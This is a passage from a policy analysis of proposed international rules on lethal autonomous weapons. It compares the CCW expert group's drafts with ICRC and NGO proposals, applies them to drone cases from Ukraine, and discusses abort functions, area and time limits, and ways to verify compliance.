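The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, contains the rules in more detail. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with the law for some other reason. It would also prohibit using one if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited". These bans mostly repeat existing law. For other autonomous weapons, states "should ensure" human judgement and control through measures that include:

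- keeping a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations
- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself
- confining the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects"

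Some of these measures were weaker by the final week of talks. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one debate, the ICRC's delegate asked states to restore the limits on the number of engagements and the types of target. The delegate noted that the draft set no maximum area or time, and that some measures required only that users "can" do something, not that they do it. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" risked making essential safeguards optional. Canada did not consider the measures existing or cumulative obligations.

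The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, scale and situation. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for two additions to the group's text. The first would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The second would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships.

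Besides the danger to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers, the ICRC fears that weapons aimed at people would spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists. In *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) support the same ban mainly on moral grounds, arguing that attacking people based on a simplified profile undermines human dignity.

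Kayser and Pletsch would also ban any autonomous weapon whose user cannot understand what triggers it, know its surroundings or limit its operation. They compare the user to a driver, who must know how the car will respond but does not need to understand the engine.

The expert group's provisions on testing and training are only recommendations. Several participants in a January consultation wanted them to be obligations, according to *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026). The December draft was firmer about accountability. Under it, states "must ensure" that they have effective internal ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

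### Five weapons under six proposals

The table applies each proposal separately. "Allowed" means only that the proposal would not limit the weapon, but the ordinary law of armed conflict would still apply. The last two columns assume the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike and Kokhanovskyy's account of the Chasiv Yar test are accurate.

| Proposal | Harpy | Piloted Lancet | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | Drone searching for soldiers |
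|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group's elements | Restricted | Allowed, with some doubt | Allowed | Restricted, or outside the text if the crew chose the target | Restricted; banned if nobody can limit its effects |
| ICRC's bans and restrictions | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed | This use banned, if the weapon counts as autonomous | Banned |
| Ban on autonomous attacks on people, by itself | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
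| Limits on target type, area and time | Restricted; radars qualify, but nine hours might not | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted; the area might qualify, but the target might not | Restricted; the area might qualify, but the target might not |
| Duty to keep an abort function | Original model banned, unless self-destruction is enough | Allowed | Allowed | Banned, unless self-destruction is enough | Unclear; the crew received no video |
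| Voluntary testing and accountability | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The Harpy is the easiest autonomous weapon to fit into these proposals because, as Sari explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), people decide before launch that hostile radars are lawful targets and set how close a match must be. However, none of the proposals specifies whether the Harpy may search for nine hours.

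The Lancet is harder to classify than its column suggests. The September description depends on what a weapon can do, so it could cover a Lancet equipped with target-selection software even when a pilot is flying it. The limits on use would probably not apply to a piloted strike, because of the exclusion for targets chosen by people. But an army has to test and review a weapon before anyone chooses a target, so it is unclear whether the Lancet would need the tests meant for autonomous weapons.

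An FPV drone with terminal guidance falls outside the description as long as it follows the object its pilot marked. If the lock slips from an army truck to a bus, the drone hits something nobody chose, but the drafters are unlikely to have meant a tracking error by "selecting a target". None of the proposals would prohibit a pilot from locking a drone on to a soldier.

The most serious disagreement concerns drones that search for soldiers. The expert group's draft did not specifically ban them, which Stop Killer Robots also criticised. Under the general rules, a drone that attacks everything it sees would probably be unlawful, because nobody could limit its effects to fighters. A government could more plausibly defend a drone that recognised one army's uniforms and searched a trench with no civilians nearby. The government would still have to explain how the drone would spare wounded or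 surrendering soldiers.

Developers might try to avoid a ban on profiles of people by using profiles of things that people carry. The ICRC's reference to profiles that "otherwise" represent people seems broad enough to cover a rifle in someone's hands. A drone that homed in on the radio signal from an FPV pilot's controller would be a harder case, because it would work much like a Harpy but target a device that a person was holding.

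### The propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous attacks on people depends on what triggers the weapon. It would not have covered the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia if, as investigators think, its software was searching for objects such as propane tanks. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines has a similar gap. It bans mines designed to explode when a person comes near, but not those designed for vehicles, although these also kill the people inside.

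The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would rule out striking a petrol station, even if an army buys fuel there. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers use temporarily but that is back in civilian service when a weapon strikes it. Software that recognises the shape of a bus or a propane tank cannot determine whether the object's use has changed.

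The December draft's phrase "military objects" is less clear. The ICRC cites that provision as an earlier version of the restriction it wants, but a government could argue that a station supplying its enemy had become a military object. For Zaporizhzhia, the lack of a clear limit on target types therefore matters more than the lack of a ban on targeting people.

Russia could also argue that the text does not cover the drone, because its crew had chosen the petrol station. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair distinguished a formation that people have identified from a class of objects within which the weapon selects the target. The petrol station resembles such a formation, while "propane tanks" is such a class.

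Drafters could settle the question by treating a weapon as autonomous whenever its software chooses between separate objects, even within one site. They would need to specify that parts of the same tank are not separate objects, or the rule would also apply to software that picks the weakest spot on a tank the weapon's pilot has already marked.

Lundgren and Wood think the September description is too broad, because many weapons that attack only equipment can also kill people, for example when debris falls on an inhabited area. In this case the breadth is useful, because a description limited to weapons meant to kill people would have left out the Molniya.

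None of these rules deals with the crash. If the same drone had been flying to a military radar in the city, it would have satisfied both ICRC additions and could still have hit the wall. To address such a crash, an area limit would have to cover the drone's approach as well as its search. The December draft's perimeter applies to the weapon's "operation", which could include the approach, but the draft does not specify this.

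Sari considers programming weapons to break off whenever an attack would require a legal judgement beyond their ability, such as weighing harm to bystanders. He acknowledges that such a weapon would be much less useful, since it would have to break off even if only civilian property was at risk. It would rarely strike anything in a city. But its software would have an easier task than software that searches for soldiers, because it would only need to detect that somebody was there, not whether that person was a fighter. If it mistook a post for a person, the only result would be a cancelled attack.

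### Aborting without a radio link

An operator cannot call off an attack through a jammed radio link. The December draft partly avoids this problem by using "and/or", so a munition that destroys itself after an hour without finding a target could satisfy the wording even if nobody could recall it. Self-destruction reduces the danger of armed drones lying in fields, but it would not protect a driver whom the software mistook for a soldier.

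States could require every autonomous weapon to break off its attack when it loses the link to its operator. This would rule out the original Harpy and the Molniya. If states applied the same rule to terminal guidance, anyone with a jammer could stop an attack, which is what armies adopted terminal guidance to prevent.

A more practical rule would allow a drone that had lost its link to finish attacking an object a person had marked, but not to choose a new target. Under this rule, the Bumblebee at Borysivka could have continued its attack, but a drone searching a road would have had to stop. States could also cap the time between lock and impact, which would limit how far away a pilot could lock on.

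Singapore objected in Geneva to wording that seemed to require constant human control. Its delegate pointed out that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. This argument works well for missile interceptors but less well for a munition that circles for hours.

Kayser and Pletsch explain that older defensive guns caused less concern because they stay in one place, fire at simple targets such as incoming missiles, and have users beside them who can switch them off. The crew of a loitering munition is usually far away and may not notice when civilians arrive.

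In the ICRC's view, the law requires people to control a weapon's effects, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. If the radio link to a drone may fail, much of that control has to come from limits set before launch. A time limit is the hardest of these to disrupt by jamming, because a clock inside the drone needs no radio. An area limit is less dependable, since a drone with faulty navigation may leave the area without detecting it.

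### The Swedish test and the limits of a boundary

Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September on a Swedish drone that relied on a map drawn by a person. Amir writes that the drone "bombed" its target, so it may have been a reusable aircraft rather than a loitering munition. In either case, software chose the target within an area that a person helped set. Limiting a weapon to an area in this way would not exclude it from the expert group's description.

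Whether such a map gives a person control depends on what they know about the place. Suppose a drone is allowed to search four square kilometres containing five army trucks. As in the earlier example, its software detects 80 per cent of the trucks, which is four of them, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless vehicles. If the area is farmland, it has eight harmless vehicles at launch and another 30 pass through each hour. A town centre of the same size has 1,000 harmless vehicles.

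| Place | Search time | Harmless vehicles | Expected false candidates | Share of candidates that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 10 minutes | 13 | 0.3 | 94% |
| Farmland | 3 hours | 98 | 2 | 67% |
| Town centre | 10 minutes | 1,000 | 20 | 17% |

A rule that capped only the size of the area would treat all three searches alike. The farmland figures also show that time matters, because vehicles can enter the area after the person has drawn its boundary.

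The two most worrying Ukrainian cases both reportedly involved a limited area. At Chasiv Yar it was the zone the ten drones searched, and in Zaporizhzhia it was a single petrol station, which is very small but a very dangerous place to send an explosive drone.

An area limit can provide real control only if people have looked at the area recently, the search is short and the target profile is narrow. Kayser and Pletsch's requirement that users know which objects might trigger the weapon is better than a fixed maximum area, although it is harder to enforce. Rules could also include both, so that the maximum still limits the area when a commander is too confident.

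A successful test strike is weak evidence of control because it does not show how often the software would have attacked something else. A better test would put harmless vehicles inside the boundary and military ones just outside it. Testers could then jam the drone's navigation and count how many of each it attacked.

### Why compliance is hard to verify

The problem that Sauer raised about inspecting weapons from the outside would remain even if inspectors could test the software. After they confirmed that a munition waits for an operator's approval, its owner could install an update that removes this step.

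The September description concerns what a weapon can do, so inspectors could classify a munition without proving which mode its crew had used. But to check the limits on area, time and targets, which concern how armies use the weapon, investigators would need to know what settings the crew chose for a particular flight.

Rules on making and selling weapons would give outsiders more to examine, such as contracts and factory records. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law. The chair removed the equivalent paragraph on 3 September, according to that day's United Nations transcript. He said that "shall" sounded like treaty language to some delegations, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the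 transfer and diversion of these weapons.

Secrecy would be a problem even for a treaty with inspections. Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the September report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Its concern is understandable, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognised tanks could build better decoys. But without the code, inspectors would have to rely on demonstrations run by the weapon's owner.

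### Logs, wreckage and testing

Before launch, a useful log would record the software version, the permitted targets, the boundary and the time limit. During the flight, it would record when the link failed, what the software detected and what commands the operator sent. This would address the main gap in the evidence from Libya. The control station should keep a copy of the settings, because the drone may be destroyed and cannot send records while its link is jammed.

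Logs would mainly help an army investigate itself. Its commanders could find out whether a crew had drawn the boundary too widely or the software had failed to enforce it. Outsiders would depend on the army to hand over the records unaltered. An army could reduce suspicion of tampering by promptly giving a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. The fingerprint would not reveal the log's contents, but it would not prove that the original entries were true. A government that denies its attacks is unlikely to join such a system during a war.

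*Target profiles* (2020), by the British group Article 36, proposed making the target profile the main object of regulation. Even when the other side will not cooperate, investigators may find such a profile in the memory of a wrecked drone if they can read it, as Ukrainian investigators say they did in Zaporizhzhia. The ICRC's proposed ban would apply to weapons "designed or used" to be triggered by people, so a drone built to attack people without approval would violate it even if its crew had sent it to attack trucks.

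To prove a violation, investigators would have to show that a match with a stored profile of a soldier could steer the drone without anyone's approval. Finding the profile in the drone's memory would not be enough, because the same software could merely label soldiers on a pilot's screen. Encryption could prevent investigators from learning what a match could do, and the side that recovers the wreckage usually has an interest in the result. Wreckage can therefore reveal some violations, but it cannot establish that an army generally follows the rules.

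Testing is the easiest remedy to adopt because an army can begin without its enemy's agreement. The December draft recommended "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use. By September the text no longer included the word "realistic", and Australia's delegate asked for it to be restored, according to another United Nations transcript. Realism matters because software that performs well on an empty range can perform badly on a busy road. Tests should include civilian vehicles, decoys and jamming, and armies should repeat them after important software updates.

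States could publish their test methods and how often a weapon mistakes harmless objects for targets without revealing how it recognises targets. Some would refuse or understate the error rate, and others could not force them to do better under voluntary standards. The results would still help an army's own commanders. A commander who knows that a drone mistakes one harmless vehicle in 50 for a target has a good reason not to send it over a town.
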